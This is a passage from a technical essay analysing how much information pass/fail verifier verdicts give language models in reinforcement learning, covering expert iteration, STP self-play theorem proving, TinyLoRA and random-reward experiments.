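Yueksel measured the gap between delivered and usable information on puzzles simple enough for an exact count. Each puzzle hides a string of binary digits. The learner must find a target of several bits, each recording whether a certain set of the hidden digits contains an odd number of 1s. Before guessing the target, it can get answers to easier odd-or-even questions about other sets of digits. One verdict is enough to answer an easier question, because if the guess "0" fails, the answer must be 1. Linear algebra then gives the number of target bits that the answers determine.

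Yueksel trained a small transformer (the type of neural network behind language models) with 0.4 million weights to predict the target from these answers. The test compared the probability the network gave the right target with the probability a perfect reasoner would give it. With 5 hidden digits, the network used essentially all the bits the answers provided. The share fell to 84% with 6 digits, 49% with 7, 14% with 8 and zero with 11.

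Each unused bit doubles the minimum number of guesses the network needs on average, and every guess requires a verifier call. With 8 hidden digits, a perfect reasoner who had seen the easier answers would need an average of 1.8 guesses before one passed, while the network needed 20.9.

With four times as much training, the network used more of the bits in three of six specially chosen puzzles. But none of the eight configurations that Yueksel tried with 8 hidden digits matched the perfect reasoner. Yueksel had also predicted that the network would use nearly all the bits that require combining only two pieces of information, but it did not.

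These were tiny networks trained from scratch on artificial puzzles, so the percentages don't apply to large language models. But the experiment shows that a network can receive enough information to determine the answer and still need many more verdicts to find it.

### The choice of problems is also information

Lean's verdict adds no information beyond the statement and the proof, but somebody had to choose the statement. A developer who trains a model on competition theorems gives it statements that people found interesting, that are nearly all true, and that have proofs of manageable length. A reasoner with unlimited time could work out from Lean's rules which statements are provable, but not which of them people would care about.

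The problems are also much longer than their answers. If a problem takes 100 tokens, and each token holds the 3 bits that Ord estimates for a model well into pre-training, then 10,000 problems hold about 3 million bits, 30 times as much as the answer key. The problems determine what the model practises, but most of their information never reaches the weights, because the update changes the probabilities of the model's attempts and doesn't train it to predict the text of the problems.

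Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, tried to do without human-written problems by having a model set and solve its own tasks. Each task involves a short Python program, an input and an output, and the model has to work out one of the three from the other two. In one type of task, the model writes a program and an input, and Python runs the program to get the correct output. The model then has to predict that output without running the program. The reward for setting a task is one minus the fraction of the model's attempts that succeed, or zero if they all succeed or all fail, so it is highest for hard tasks that the model can sometimes solve.

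A model with 7 billion weights gained 10.9 points in its average mathematics score, and a version specialized in code gained 15.2 points. Python, like Lean's kernel, contains no facts about the task, because the output follows from the program, the input and public rules. The gains are therefore good evidence that a model can improve when the verdicts it receives supply almost no Shannon information.

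The training still relied on some outside input, since the base models had learned from human text and the researchers chose the programming language, task types and rewards. Because the gains in mathematics came from practice on programming puzzles, the training may mostly have helped the models use what they already knew.

### In what sense the loop is closed

Whether a training loop with a verifier is closed depends partly on where one draws its boundary. *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games* (Schaul, 2024) defines a closed system as one with no inputs or outputs. It gives a hypothetical example that contains a model, Lean and a collection of theorems and conjectures. The model earns a point for each new verified proof of a statement in the collection, and it can store its own lemmas for later use. Eventually it proves the Riemann hypothesis, and an outside observer stops the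 system.

Zenil and colleagues instead call a loop closed to the extent that the same family of models produces the training targets, the evidence and the evaluations, with no independent signal of what is correct. A proof checker keeps the loop open even if the model writes nearly all the training text, because it can reject a proof no matter how confident the model is. Answer checkers and unit tests also keep the loop open, as long as the model can't alter them.

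The two definitions are compatible. Schaul's example receives no input after it starts, but its verdicts still don't depend on the model's own assessment. The verifiers differ in how much Shannon information they can supply from outside the model.

| Verifier | What the verdict depends on besides the attempt | Shannon information it can add to the problems |
|---|---|---|
| Answer checker | The stored answer | At most the size of the key; none if the answers follow from the problems |
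| Unit tests | The tested inputs and expected outputs | The developer's choices that the task leaves open |
| Lean's kernel | The statement and Lean's public rules | None |

If the set of statements is fixed, Lean's verdicts never add new Shannon information to the training loop. Verdicts from unit tests or an answer key of outside facts can add information until they have revealed everything they can about the tests or the key. Adding new problems lets new information in again in every case.

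A model with limited computing power can keep learning despite closure in Shannon's sense. The verifier supplies usable information as long as the model makes attempts whose verdicts it can't predict. On a fixed set of problems, this may end when the model reliably solves some and reliably fails the rest. For self-training in general, *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) proposes tracking how much learnable information the model's own samples still provide, and adding outside examples once that amount has stayed below a threshold for two rounds.

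## How expert iteration turns verdicts into training examples

Expert iteration is the simplest way to use verdicts to change a model's weights. The model trains by imitating its own passing attempts, so the verdict determines only whether an attempt goes into the training data.

### The loop

One round has six steps:

1. The model writes one or more attempts at each problem in a collection.
2. The verifier marks each attempt as a pass or a fail.
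3. The training program deletes the failures.
4. It removes duplicates from what is left.
5. A copy of the model trains on the remaining attempts by imitation. For each token, the update raises the probability of that token given the ones before it, as in pre-training.
6. The trained copy writes the attempts for the next round.

Removing duplicates matters because a model may write the same short solution many times, and training on every copy would make the model even more likely to write it. In *Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning*, Polu, Han and colleagues (2022) removed duplicates across all rounds so far and found that this helped keep expert iteration stable.

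Many versions of expert iteration start each round of training from the base model instead of the latest trained copy. Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) found in *Beyond Human Data* that this gave similar results on the training task and much better results on other tasks.

### From theorem provers to general reasoning

Anthony, Tian and Barber introduced expert iteration in 2017. Their expert was the model combined with a tree search, which found better moves than the model alone. The model then learned to imitate the expert. In most later work with language models, the expert is just the model plus a filter.

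Theorem proving was an early application. Polu and Sutskever (2020), in *Generative Language Modeling for Automated Theorem Proving*, built a prover called GPT-f for Metamath, a formal proof language. They found it important to retrain the prover's value function over several rounds. This function estimates how promising an unfinished proof is.

Two years later, Polu and colleagues ran the full loop in Lean with a model of 774 million weights. Each attempt was a search that tried many tactics. After eight rounds on about 25,000 theorems from Lean's mathematics library, the success rate of a single search on held-out theorems rose from 56.3% to 62.6%. The model had already trained on the library's human proof of every training theorem, but training on its own proofs still improved it. By the end, its own proofs made up more than 90% of the training data.

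*STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied the idea to reasoning in ordinary language. The researchers gave GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, a few worked examples and had it write out its reasoning for multiple-choice questions about everyday situations. They kept the reasoning that led to the right answer and trained the original model on it. The final model scored 72.5%, close to the 73.0% of a model 30 times larger trained only on the answers.

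STaR used only the model's most likely attempt at each question, while ReST, which Gulcehre and colleagues introduced in 2023, sampled many. Singh and colleagues adapted ReST to pass/fail verdicts and tested it on competition mathematics and introductory programming. The larger models gained more from training on their own solutions that passed than on human-written ones. The gains shrank after a couple of rounds, possibly because the models were overfitting to the few thousand training problems.

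Many developers now train general reasoning models with GRPO or a variant of it, but expert iteration remains common in theorem proving, according to *Bourbaki* (2025). A 2026 conference paper, *Propose, Solve, Verify*, uses expert iteration to train a model that writes programs and formal proofs that they are correct.

### A one-bit verdict and thousands of training tokens

Imitating a kept attempt of 5,000 tokens trains the model on 5,000 next-token predictions. This doesn't exceed the limit of one bit per verdict, because the model wrote those tokens itself. If it trained on all its attempts, including failures, the updates would cancel out on average, since the attempts already occur as often as the model's own probabilities imply. Any consistent change therefore has to come from using the verdicts to filter the attempts.

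The size of that change has an exact formula. Let a(y) be the probability that the current model writes the attempt y, and let p be its pass rate. A model that wrote only passing attempts, in the same proportions as now, would have the probabilities

$$q(y) = \begin{cases} a(y)/p & \text{if } y \text{ passes} \\ 0 & \text{if } y \text{ fails} \end{cases}$$

This is the filtered model. Each passing attempt becomes 1/p times as likely as before.

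The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another. For each attempt, it takes the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, then averages the results over attempts drawn from the first distribution:

$$D(q \,\|\, a) = \sum_y q(y)\,\log_2 \frac{q(y)}{a(y)}$$

It is zero if the distributions are the same. For the filtered model, the ratio is 1/p for every attempt that can occur, so the average is simply

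$$D(q \,\|\, a) = \log_2 \frac{1}{p}$$

If a model passes 1% of the time, a pass carries 6.6 bits of information. A model trained to produce only the original's passing outputs, in their original proportions, differs from the original by the same 6.6 bits, measured by KL divergence. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, proves that every other policy that always passes is further from the original model. Smaller improvements need smaller changes, and by Dymetman's formula, raising the pass rate from 1% to 50% takes at least 2.3 bits.

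Suppose 1% of a model's attempts pass, and one passing attempt is 5,000 tokens long, with an average uncertainty of one bit per token. The model's probability of writing that exact attempt is then 2 to the power −5,000. Filtering out the failures makes the attempt 100 times as likely, which raises the exponent to about −4,993.4. This is a change of about 6.6 bits, or 0.0013 bits per token.

More passing attempts at the same problem give the model a fuller sample of the filtered distribution. That distribution stays the same distance from the model that wrote the attempts, so each extra pass doesn't add another 6.6 bits to this change.

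Training only approximates the filtered model, because the file contains a limited number of passing samples and the network may not be able to reproduce their distribution.

### The cost of throwing failures away

Finding one pass takes 1/p episodes on average. At a pass rate of 0.01, that is 100 episodes for one kept attempt worth 6.64 bits, or 0.066 bits per episode. The maximum at this pass rate, H(p), is 0.081 bits per episode. The missing 0.014 bits were in the discarded failures. Each failure carries very little information, but failures make up 99% of the attempts.

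| Pass rate | Bits per kept attempt | Bits per episode from passes | Ceiling, H(p) | Share lost with the failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.15 | 0.137 | 0.469 | 71% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 3.32 | 0.332 | 0.469 | 29% |
| 0.01 | 6.64 | 0.066 | 0.081 | 18% |
| 0.001 | 9.97 | 0.0100 | 0.0114 | 13% |

Discarding failures therefore wastes the least information on hard problems. It wastes more on easy ones, where failures are rare and each one carries more information than a success.

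Some versions recover part of this information. For the Lean prover, Polu and colleagues kept the intermediate goals that successful searches had reached but not proved. They used these as negative examples for the value function, though some may have been provable.

### Imitation as half of a policy gradient

The policy gradient for one attempt is (1 − b) × s after a pass and −b × s after a failure, where s is the update that makes the attempt more likely and b is the baseline, usually the average reward. If b is zero, the update is s after a pass and zero after a failure, which is the rule for imitating passes. Zelikman and colleagues derive STaR as an approximation to a policy gradient in this way, and *Iterative RandOpt* (Gan and Isola, 2026) places STaR, ReST and a similar method, RAFT, in the same family.

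When the baseline b is the average reward, failures also contribute to the update. If one of 100 attempts passes, b is 0.01. The pass gets a weight of 0.99 and each failure gets −0.01, so the total weight of the 99 failures is equal in size to that of the single pass. Expert iteration keeps only the part of this update that comes from passes.

On average, the two halves point in the same direction. Because s averages to zero over all of a model's attempts,

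$$p\,\bar{s}_{+} = -(1-p)\,\bar{s}_{-}$$

where s̄₊ is the average of s over passes and s̄₋ the average over failures. The left side is the average update from rewarding passes alone, and the right side is the average update from penalizing failures alone. With unlimited attempts and very small steps, a developer could discard either half without changing the result.

Real training uses a few attempts per problem and often takes several steps on each batch, so chance affects the result. When the model always solves a problem, GRPO's update for it is zero, while imitation still strengthens whichever solutions happened to be sampled. These random changes cancel out on average, but a solution that isn't sampled for several rounds can become so rare that the model never produces it again.

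Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, compared the methods on mathematics problems, with four attempts per problem for RAFT and GRPO. RAFT trains the model to imitate only the attempts that pass. RAFT++ also corrects for changes in the model since it wrote the attempts, and caps the size of updates. Reinforce, a basic policy gradient method, gave each pass a reward of 1 and each failure a reward of −1, with no baseline. The scores are average accuracy on three benchmarks.

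| Method | Failures | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 23.6% | 13.1% |
| RAFT | Discarded | 52.3% | 25.9% |
| RAFT++ | Discarded | 56.1% | 27.6% |
| Reinforce | Penalized equally | 53.9% | 24.2% |
| PPO | Compared with a learned prediction | 52.5% | 26.9% |
| GRPO | Compared with the group | 56.3% | 28.4% |

GRPO led RAFT++ by only 0.2 points on one model and 0.8 on the other. RAFT++ learned faster for about the first 100 rounds, then slowed as its outputs became less varied, and GRPO overtook it.

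Reinforce did worse than RAFT++ on both models, so training on failed attempts can do harm if the method uses them badly. When every attempt at a problem fails, Reinforce makes all of them less likely without any example of what to do instead. Dropping these groups of failed attempts improved Reinforce more than any other single change that Xiong and colleagues tested, and they attribute most of GRPO's advantage over Reinforce to ignoring such groups. This explanation seems incomplete, because subtracting the group's average reward also gives these groups zero weight, but that change alone did not raise the training reward.

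Two other studies trained models on passes alone and on failures alone. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports that penalizing failures alone often matched or beat PPO and GRPO while keeping the outputs varied. *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) also found that failures preserved variety and passes reduced it. But in its experiments, training on either alone damaged the model's reasoning more and more as training continued. The equality above explains how a model can learn from failures alone, but it doesn't show which result is more typical.

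### Why variety can collapse

A pass/fail verdict can't rank one pass above another. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) demonstrates this with a task in which a model draws a box around an object in a picture. The score is the overlap between the model's box and the correct one. One model trained on verdicts that passed any box scoring above 0.5, so training didn't favor an accurate box over one that barely passed. Only 30% of its boxes met a stricter standard of 0.75, compared with about 63% for models that trained on the stricter verdict or on the score itself.

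Dymetman points out that a policy that always writes the same correct answer earns the same reward as one that uses every correct method the base model can use, so the reward alone doesn't prevent a loss of variety. A penalty for moving away from the base model should favor the filtered model, which keeps correct answers in their original proportions, but this works only if the network can represent the filtered model and training can reach it.

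Dymetman tests the problem on a model small enough for exact calculation. The model writes three digits, each 0, 1 or 2, and the sequence passes if the first and last digits match. Nine of the 27 possible sequences pass. But the model's last digit depends only on the middle one, so it can't copy the first digit directly. When Dymetman made the penalty weak, the model put 97% of its probability on the sequence 0, 0, 0. By contrast, the filtered model would give about 49% to the six passing sequences whose middle digit differs from the other two.

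Imitation instead fits a model to a large file of passes, which minimizes D(q‖π), where q is the filtered model and π is the model in training. This measure becomes very large if π almost never writes something that q writes often, so minimizing it favors covering all the passing attempts. In the three-digit example, the best fit by this measure avoids collapse and stays much closer to the filtered model, but it passes only 39% of the time, barely more than the base model's 35%.

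Expert iteration loses variety in practice because it trains on a small file of passes in each of several rounds. A small file will usually lack a rare correct method, and training without that method tends to make it even rarer, as with GRPO's groups. This fits the rapid loss of variety that Xiong and colleagues saw in RAFT++. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) notes that variety can also fall during ordinary supervised fine-tuning, which doesn't use verdicts.

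Developers can rank passing attempts by measures other than the verdict. The value function in the 2022 Lean prover favored short proofs, and the average length of the proofs it found for the training theorems fell from 4.8 steps to 4.0. In *STP*, Dong and Ma (2025) give each proof less weight if the model has found many others for the same statement. They also favor proofs that are short or that Lean can check quickly.

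### Problems that never pass

If the model fails every attempt at a problem, expert iteration adds no examples of that problem to the training data. Zelikman and colleagues found that STaR eventually stopped solving new training problems for this reason. To address this, they showed the model the correct answer, asked it for reasoning that led there, and trained it on that reasoning as though there had been no hint. For a question with five equally likely choices, the hint supplies 2.3 bits at once. Singh and colleagues found in early tests that giving such hints produced many more solutions with a right answer and wrong reasoning, and they did not adopt the method.

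Another remedy is to train on problems with a wide range of difficulty, so that solving the easier ones helps the model learn to solve harder ones. Polu and colleagues generated 5,600 inequalities at seven levels of difficulty, without proofs. At the hardest level, expert iteration proved 6 of 800, while repeated sampling from a model that was not retrained proved none. This shows that the loop can solve at least a few problems that its starting model could not solve with similar effort.

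A fixed collection still runs out of useful problems. Dong and Ma measured this on LeanWorkbook, a collection of about 89,000 statements that they had translated for another proof assistant, Isabelle. When their model had proved 11.4% of the statements, it made 2.5 million attempts at the rest, and only 131 succeeded. At that pass rate, the 2.5 million verdicts together carried at most about 2,000 bits.

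Their system, the Self-play Theorem Prover (STP), writes new problems for itself. The same model plays two roles, a conjecturer that proposes statements and a prover that tries to prove them. Each round works as follows:

1. The conjecturer sees a statement that the model has already proved, the proof, and usually a lemma from it (a smaller theorem that the proof relies on). It writes a related statement.
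2. The prover makes 32 attempts at each new conjecture and at each unproved statement in the original collection.
3. The proof assistant checks the attempts, and the prover trains on correct proofs of statements it proved in fewer than half of its attempts.
4. The conjecturer trains on conjectures that the prover managed to prove in at most a quarter of its attempts.

The fourth step steers the conjecturer toward problems with informative verdicts. If a conjecture passes between 1 and 8 times in 32 attempts, each verdict gives at most 0.20 to 0.81 bits, depending on the pass rate. In one example, the model started from the fact that 1 + x² ≤ (1 + x)² for x between 0 and 1. It generated the conjecture that (1 + x)²ⁿ ≥ 1 + xⁿ for every positive integer n, which is harder but can be proved with similar techniques.

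Rewarding difficulty alone could produce statements that are merely complicated. Dong and Ma therefore drop the 20% of the remaining conjectures with the shortest proofs relative to the length of the statement. They also give more weight to conjectures that resemble the unproved statements in the collection, so that the conjecturer doesn't generate statements on only one topic.

The prover succeeded on at least 47% of the conjectures. In the main experiment, which used Lean, STP ran for 48 rounds and generated 3.6 million conjectures and 241 million attempted proofs. It proved 28.5% of LeanWorkbook, while the best earlier result from expert iteration was 13.2%. That earlier result came from a different model. However, STP also progressed faster than expert iteration when Dong and Ma ran both from the same starting model with the same number of attempts. On miniF2F, a separate set of school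 competition problems, the share solved within 3,200 attempts rose from 53.3% for the starting model to 65.0%.

STP proved 28.5% of the statements, but a larger share of the provable ones, because many of the statements are false or lack a necessary assumption. Dong and Ma checked 20 of the unproved statements by hand and found that only 7 were provable. They estimate that a perfect prover would prove between 39% and 69% of the full set.

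The new conjectures add no Shannon information from outside, but they provide a steady supply of verdicts that the model can't yet predict. However, according to *LeanConjecturer* (2025), STP's conjectures tend to cluster on particular topics even when the starting statements are diverse, and the constant change in training data can make the process unstable. Dong and Ma deal with the instability by training their final model from the base model after self-play ends, on data that includes correct proofs from the whole run.

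## Whether few bits mean little learning

The small totals invite a simple argument:

1. A pass/fail verdict carries at most one bit.
2. To get each verdict, the model has to write a whole episode, which may run to thousands or even millions of tokens.
3. A model can't learn more than its training signal contains.
4. Therefore, training on verdicts can teach a model only a little.

The first step is a theorem. The second is true of reasoning models, whose long episodes make each bit expensive, but a developer who can pay for five million episodes still gets up to five million bits. The third holds for Shannon information from outside the model but fails for usable information, because a model can get better at using what its weights already contain.

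Even if all three steps always held, the conclusion would still depend on the premise that a large improvement takes many bits. Researchers have tested this premise by restricting how much of a model can change during training.

### How small a change is enough

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes a model's weights and trains a small addition to them, the adapter. For each weight matrix W, the adapted model uses

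$$W' = W + \gamma BA$$

where γ is a constant and training changes only the matrices B and A. At rank 1, the smallest setting, B is a single column and A a single row. A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds 16.8 million numbers, while its rank-1 adapter holds 8,192.

Thinking Machines Lab's figure of 320,000 bits comes from an experiment that compared adapters with full training on competition problems from the MATH dataset. The company chose Llama-3.1-8B because the Qwen models' pre-training included data that improves their mathematics, which makes it harder to see what later training adds. A rank-1 adapter with 3 million trainable numbers reached the same peak accuracy, within the noise, as training all 8 billion weights. The same happened on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. In a larger run on harder problems, Qwen3-8B-Base learned at almost the same rate with every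 adapter size. When the company trained models to imitate text instead, small adapters fell behind on large datasets because they ran out of capacity.

The company had expected verdicts to need little capacity, since 3 million numbers is almost ten times 320,000 bits. The margin is actually wider, because at 16 bits each, those numbers could hold 48 million bits, 150 times the most the verdicts could supply. The result is therefore consistent with the bit count, but it would also be consistent with a signal with 100 times as many bits. The company predicts that an adapter could reproduce the training of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, with its 5.3 million bits, but it didn't test this.

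Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, set a much tighter limit. Their method, TinyLoRA, computes

$$W' = W + U\Sigma M V^{\top}, \qquad M = v_1P_1 + v_2P_2 + \dots + v_uP_u$$

Here U, Σ and V come from a standard decomposition of the original matrix W, and the matrices Pᵢ are random and fixed in advance. Training changes only the numbers v₁ to v_u, which many weight matrices can share. Changing one of these numbers shifts every matrix that shares it in a preset direction.

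The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the 7,500 training problems in GSM8K. The model attempted each problem four times in each of three rounds, which gave 90,000 verdicts. For comparison, they trained the same model to imitate worked solutions.

| Numbers trained | Size of the change | Accuracy after training on verdicts | Accuracy after imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 76% | 76% |
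| 13 | 26 bytes | 91% | 83% |
| 120 | 240 bytes | 95% | 84% |

Anyone with the original model and the fixed matrices could rebuild the 91% model from 26 bytes, or 208 bits. The change therefore can't hold more than 208 bits of information, although the verdicts could have delivered up to 90,000. A change this small produced a 15-point gain, which is direct evidence against the missing premise.

The size of that gain is less certain. The same paper also lists an untrained score of 88.2% for this model on GSM8K, taken from other researchers' work, and 91.8% for a 13-number version trained on harder problems, a gain of under 4 points. Different prompts or answer formats might explain why this gain is smaller. If so, part of the 15 points came from learning to present answers as the checker expected.

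This doubt applies less to the harder tests. Training 13 numbers raised the average score across six benchmarks from 40.3% to 50.1%, and training 196 raised it to 53.2%. Training all 7.6 billion weights gave 55.2%, so training 13 numbers produced about two-thirds of the full gain. That fraction is approximate because the baseline and the full-training score again come from other work.

The comparison with imitation is also limited because the worked solutions came from elsewhere, whereas expert iteration trains a model on its own passing attempts. Morris and colleagues suggest that imitation needs more capacity because the model has to fit every token of a solution, including wording that doesn't affect whether the answer is right. When a model trains on verdicts, features that help an attempt pass consistently correlate with reward, and the effects of irrelevant features average out over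 many attempts.

They also theorize that so few numbers could suffice because the model may already store the knowledge it needs and have to change only its style, for example by writing longer solutions. Differences between models fit this theory. Llama models needed about ten times as many trained numbers as Qwen models to reach the same performance, and Llama barely improved with fewer than five. Qwen may have seen similar problems in pre-training.

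### Small changes are easier to trust

A small change also limits how much a model can memorize. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, turn this into a guarantee about problems the model has never seen. For pass/fail rewards, their theorem gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

$$\text{true accuracy} \ge \text{training accuracy} - \left(1+\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\right)\sqrt{\frac{C\ln 2 + 2\ln C + \ln(2/\delta)}{2m}}$$

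where m is the number of training problems, n is the number of attempts used to measure accuracy on each, and C is the compressed size of the change in bits.

C appears because C bits can describe at most 2^C different models. With more models to choose from, it is more likely that one of them does well on the training problems by luck. Using more training problems makes this less likely.

The formula subtracts about 10 percentage points for 208 bits, 7,500 problems and 95% confidence, if n is large. For a rank-1 adapter of 48 million bits, it subtracts about 4,700 points, so it gives no guarantee.

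To get a small C, Zhu and colleagues first trained Qwen3.5-4B on verdicts with an ordinary adapter. They then used this model as a teacher to score every token written by a student with a TinyLoRA adapter. Finally, they rounded each of the student's trained numbers to one of five values. The student kept 84–97% of the teacher's accuracy.

They did this for mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, with about 439,000 to 2.5 million problems in each area. The guaranteed accuracy was 9–51% above the base model's measured accuracy and 6–11% below the student's. For mathematics, the size of the penalty implies the compressed change took up roughly a kilobyte.

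So a kilobyte can hold an improvement that carries over to new problems. But the theorem measures only the size of the final change, not how much information the teacher's verdicts and token-by-token scores delivered during training. An improvement that is short to write down can still take a long search to find, as when 90,000 verdicts went into choosing 208 bits.

The guarantee covers only new problems drawn from the same source as the training problems. Zhu and colleagues say that training gave the model new capabilities, but the guarantee concerns average accuracy, which could rise either because the model learned a new skill or because it used an old one more reliably.

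### What a bit is worth

Suppose a developer trains N copies of a model, tests them all with a verifier and keeps the best. The choice amounts to a number from 1 to N, so it can carry at most log₂ N bits. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, state this as a lemma. If V is the verifier, C the collection of candidates and C_K the one selected, then

$$I(V; C_K \mid C) \le \log_2 N$$

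Choosing among eight copies therefore provides at most 3 bits. The lemma does not limit how much better the chosen copy can be. According to the paper, one bit is enough to choose between a perfect candidate and a poor one.

The same thing can happen inside a single model. Suppose it uses each of two methods for algebra problems half the time. One passes 90% of the time and the other 30%, but nothing in the model indicates which is better. Identifying the better method takes 1 bit, and a single verdict provides 0.30 bits about it if the method used is known. Five verdicts on one method are enough to identify the better one about 94% of the time. If the model then always uses the 90% method, its pass rate on every algebra problem, including ones it has never seen, rises from 60% to 90%.

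When a model has to learn unrelated facts, learning one doesn't help with the next, so a thousand facts of 10 bits each take 10,000 bits. The value of a bit therefore depends on how much of the model's behavior it changes. A few bits can greatly improve a model that already has many skills but uses them unreliably.

The AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that verdicts supply few bits, but nearly all of them are signal. Pre-training supplies bits about every next token, most of which have little to do with completing a given task, while a verdict bears directly on the task. In Millidge's view, this explains why training on verdicts can improve a model within tens of steps, even though it provides so little information per token. Millidge also accepts that the scarcity of bits limits what verdicts can teach. A base model can learn behavior that is a few bits away from what it already does,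 but it couldn't learn a language from scratch this way.

The TinyLoRA result supports this account, since imitation needed far more trainable parameters for a smaller gain. But the account relies partly on the weakly supported claim that imitating a model's own successes works less well than a policy gradient. The best imitation method in Xiong and colleagues' comparison came within a point of GRPO.

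The phrase "nearly all signal" also describes the pass/fail verdict better than the resulting update. GRPO treats every token in an attempt the same, so most of any single update reflects chance details of what the model wrote.

Patel also concedes that the bits are valuable, because pre-training text rarely records how to recover from a mistake in the middle of a task. But Patel argues that they are available only at decent pass rates. A model that almost never succeeds learns almost nothing, so pre-training has to provide most of the ability first. The arithmetic is sound, but a decent pass rate can be quite low. In one experiment by Mao and colleagues, a model initially solved 2.5% of held-out arithmetic problems, a pass rate at which a verdict carries 0.17 bits. It gained an average of 79.5 points from 500 training steps.

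### Gains from coin tosses

Replacing the verdicts with coin tosses can show how much of a gain depends on them. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reports the best-known result, in which random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, a standard set of competition problems, by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct verdicts. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse, and the gains largely vanished on the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME).

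The coin tosses can't have taught the model which answers were right. If R is the random reward, C now stands for whether the attempt is correct, H is the training history and X the problem, then

$$I(R; C \mid H, X) = 0$$

Mao and colleagues also prove the stronger statement that replacing the answer key with a completely different one would not change training on coin tosses at all.

Memorization explains at least part of the Qwen result. Given the first 60% of each problem in MATH-500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed the rest in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) argues that random rewards switch the model from reasoning to recalling memorized answers. Another explanation is that GRPO's cap on updates favors whatever the model already tends to write, which for Qwen is reasoning in the style of computer code. *Exploration vs Exploitation*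 (2025) disputes both accounts. It reports no overlap between its training data and Qwen's listed sources, and concludes that the cap's effect is too small to explain the gains.

Mao and colleagues reduced the risk of memorized answers by generating 1,000 arithmetic word problems from templates and holding out 200 for testing. They then trained versions of OLMo-2-7B, an open model, saved at different stages of its development:

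- Early in pre-training, after 34 billion tokens, neither correct verdicts nor coin tosses raised its accuracy by more than about half a point on average.
- At the end of pre-training, correct verdicts produced the 79.5-point gain, and coin tosses produced 4.3 points.
- Soon afterward, the developers had moved on to mid-training, a stage with more carefully chosen and task-focused text. After 5 billion tokens of it, coin tosses raised accuracy from 13.5% by an average of 26.8 points. Four of the eight runs ended between 59.0% and 77.5%.

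Training on coin tosses had an erratic effect. Across twelve versions from mid-training, the average result ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, and only three versions averaged a gain of more than 10 points.

Random rewards can improve a model because their updates cancel out only on average. If a fair coin decides each reward, every pattern of rewards in a group is as likely as its opposite, which would reverse the update. Each run still moves the weights, and some runs happen to move them toward a habit that helps the model answer more problems correctly. This works only if a small change to the weights is enough to produce such a habit.

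Two further tests suggest that the gains come from the model and the prompt. In the first, the researchers trained two versions of the model, one from just before mid-training began and one from just after, on the same attempts with the same random rewards. The later version gained 4.5 points on average from one set of attempts and 13.7 from another, while the earlier version gained 0.6 and 2.9. In the second, they replaced each problem's text with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem and show the reasoning. A version from late in mid-training started at 20.5%, and its best run out of 32 finished at 68.5%. Without the instruction, no run ever scored above 23%.

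Identifying the best of 32 runs does require correct answers, but by the selection lemma the choice carries at most 5 bits. In this case, that choice made the difference between a model that solved a fifth of the problems and one that solved two-thirds.

Models therefore vary widely in how much they need correct verdicts. Coin tosses produced about three-quarters as large a gain as correct verdicts for Qwen on MATH-500, but only about a twentieth as large for OLMo-2 at the end of pre-training. A rising score during training is poor evidence of how much a model learned from the verdicts unless the researchers also report results without them.

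### Depth and breadth

In the essay for Oxford AIGI, Ord accepts that training on verdicts works but argues that the scarcity of information limits the breadth of what a model learns. DeepMind's game-playing programs reached superhuman skill at individual games, but training on one Atari game usually made it harder to learn another. Pre-training, by contrast, covers thousands of subjects that nobody deliberately chose, and GPT-3 and GPT-4 had abilities that surprised their developers. Ord expected such surprises to become rarer as companies shifted toward training on verdicts, with progress concentrated on the tasks they selected.

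Ord presents this as a hypothesis and grants that the value of information depends on its content, since much internet text is of little use to anyone. The hypothesis is most convincing for knowledge. A model won't learn the politics of the Ming dynasty from verdicts on mathematics problems, however it is updated. The hypothesis is less convincing for methods, because a habit such as checking one's work takes few bits to strengthen and could help in many subjects.

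The evidence on transfer is mixed. In *Absolute Zero*, practice on programming puzzles alone made models better at mathematics. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, cites controlled experiments in which training on verdicts about mathematics answers preserved or improved several other abilities more reliably than imitation did. But it also cites work in which the resulting reasoning helped much less with general questions than with checkable ones. *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026) describes how a model can learn the intended strategy on its training tasks and then fall back on a brittle substitute when the tasks look different.

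Patel's explanation is that a verdict can't distinguish an attempt that passed by using a general method from one that passed by matching the problem to a familiar type. If the model writes the second kind more often, training strengthens it more often, and the general method becomes rarer. The same process eliminates rare correct solutions from a group. It doesn't depend on the number of bits, because a richer reward that favored the same shortcut would have the same result.

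### New abilities or better use of old ones

If so few bits are enough, perhaps the base model could already do everything that the trained model can. Researchers usually test this with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a problem passes. At pass rate p it is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

In a 2025 study, Yue and colleagues found that trained models did better than base models with one attempt, but base models often solved more problems when both had hundreds. They concluded that training makes a model more likely to use solutions it could already produce, an effect known as sharpening.

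*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the pattern with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, trained for 20 passes through the MATH dataset.

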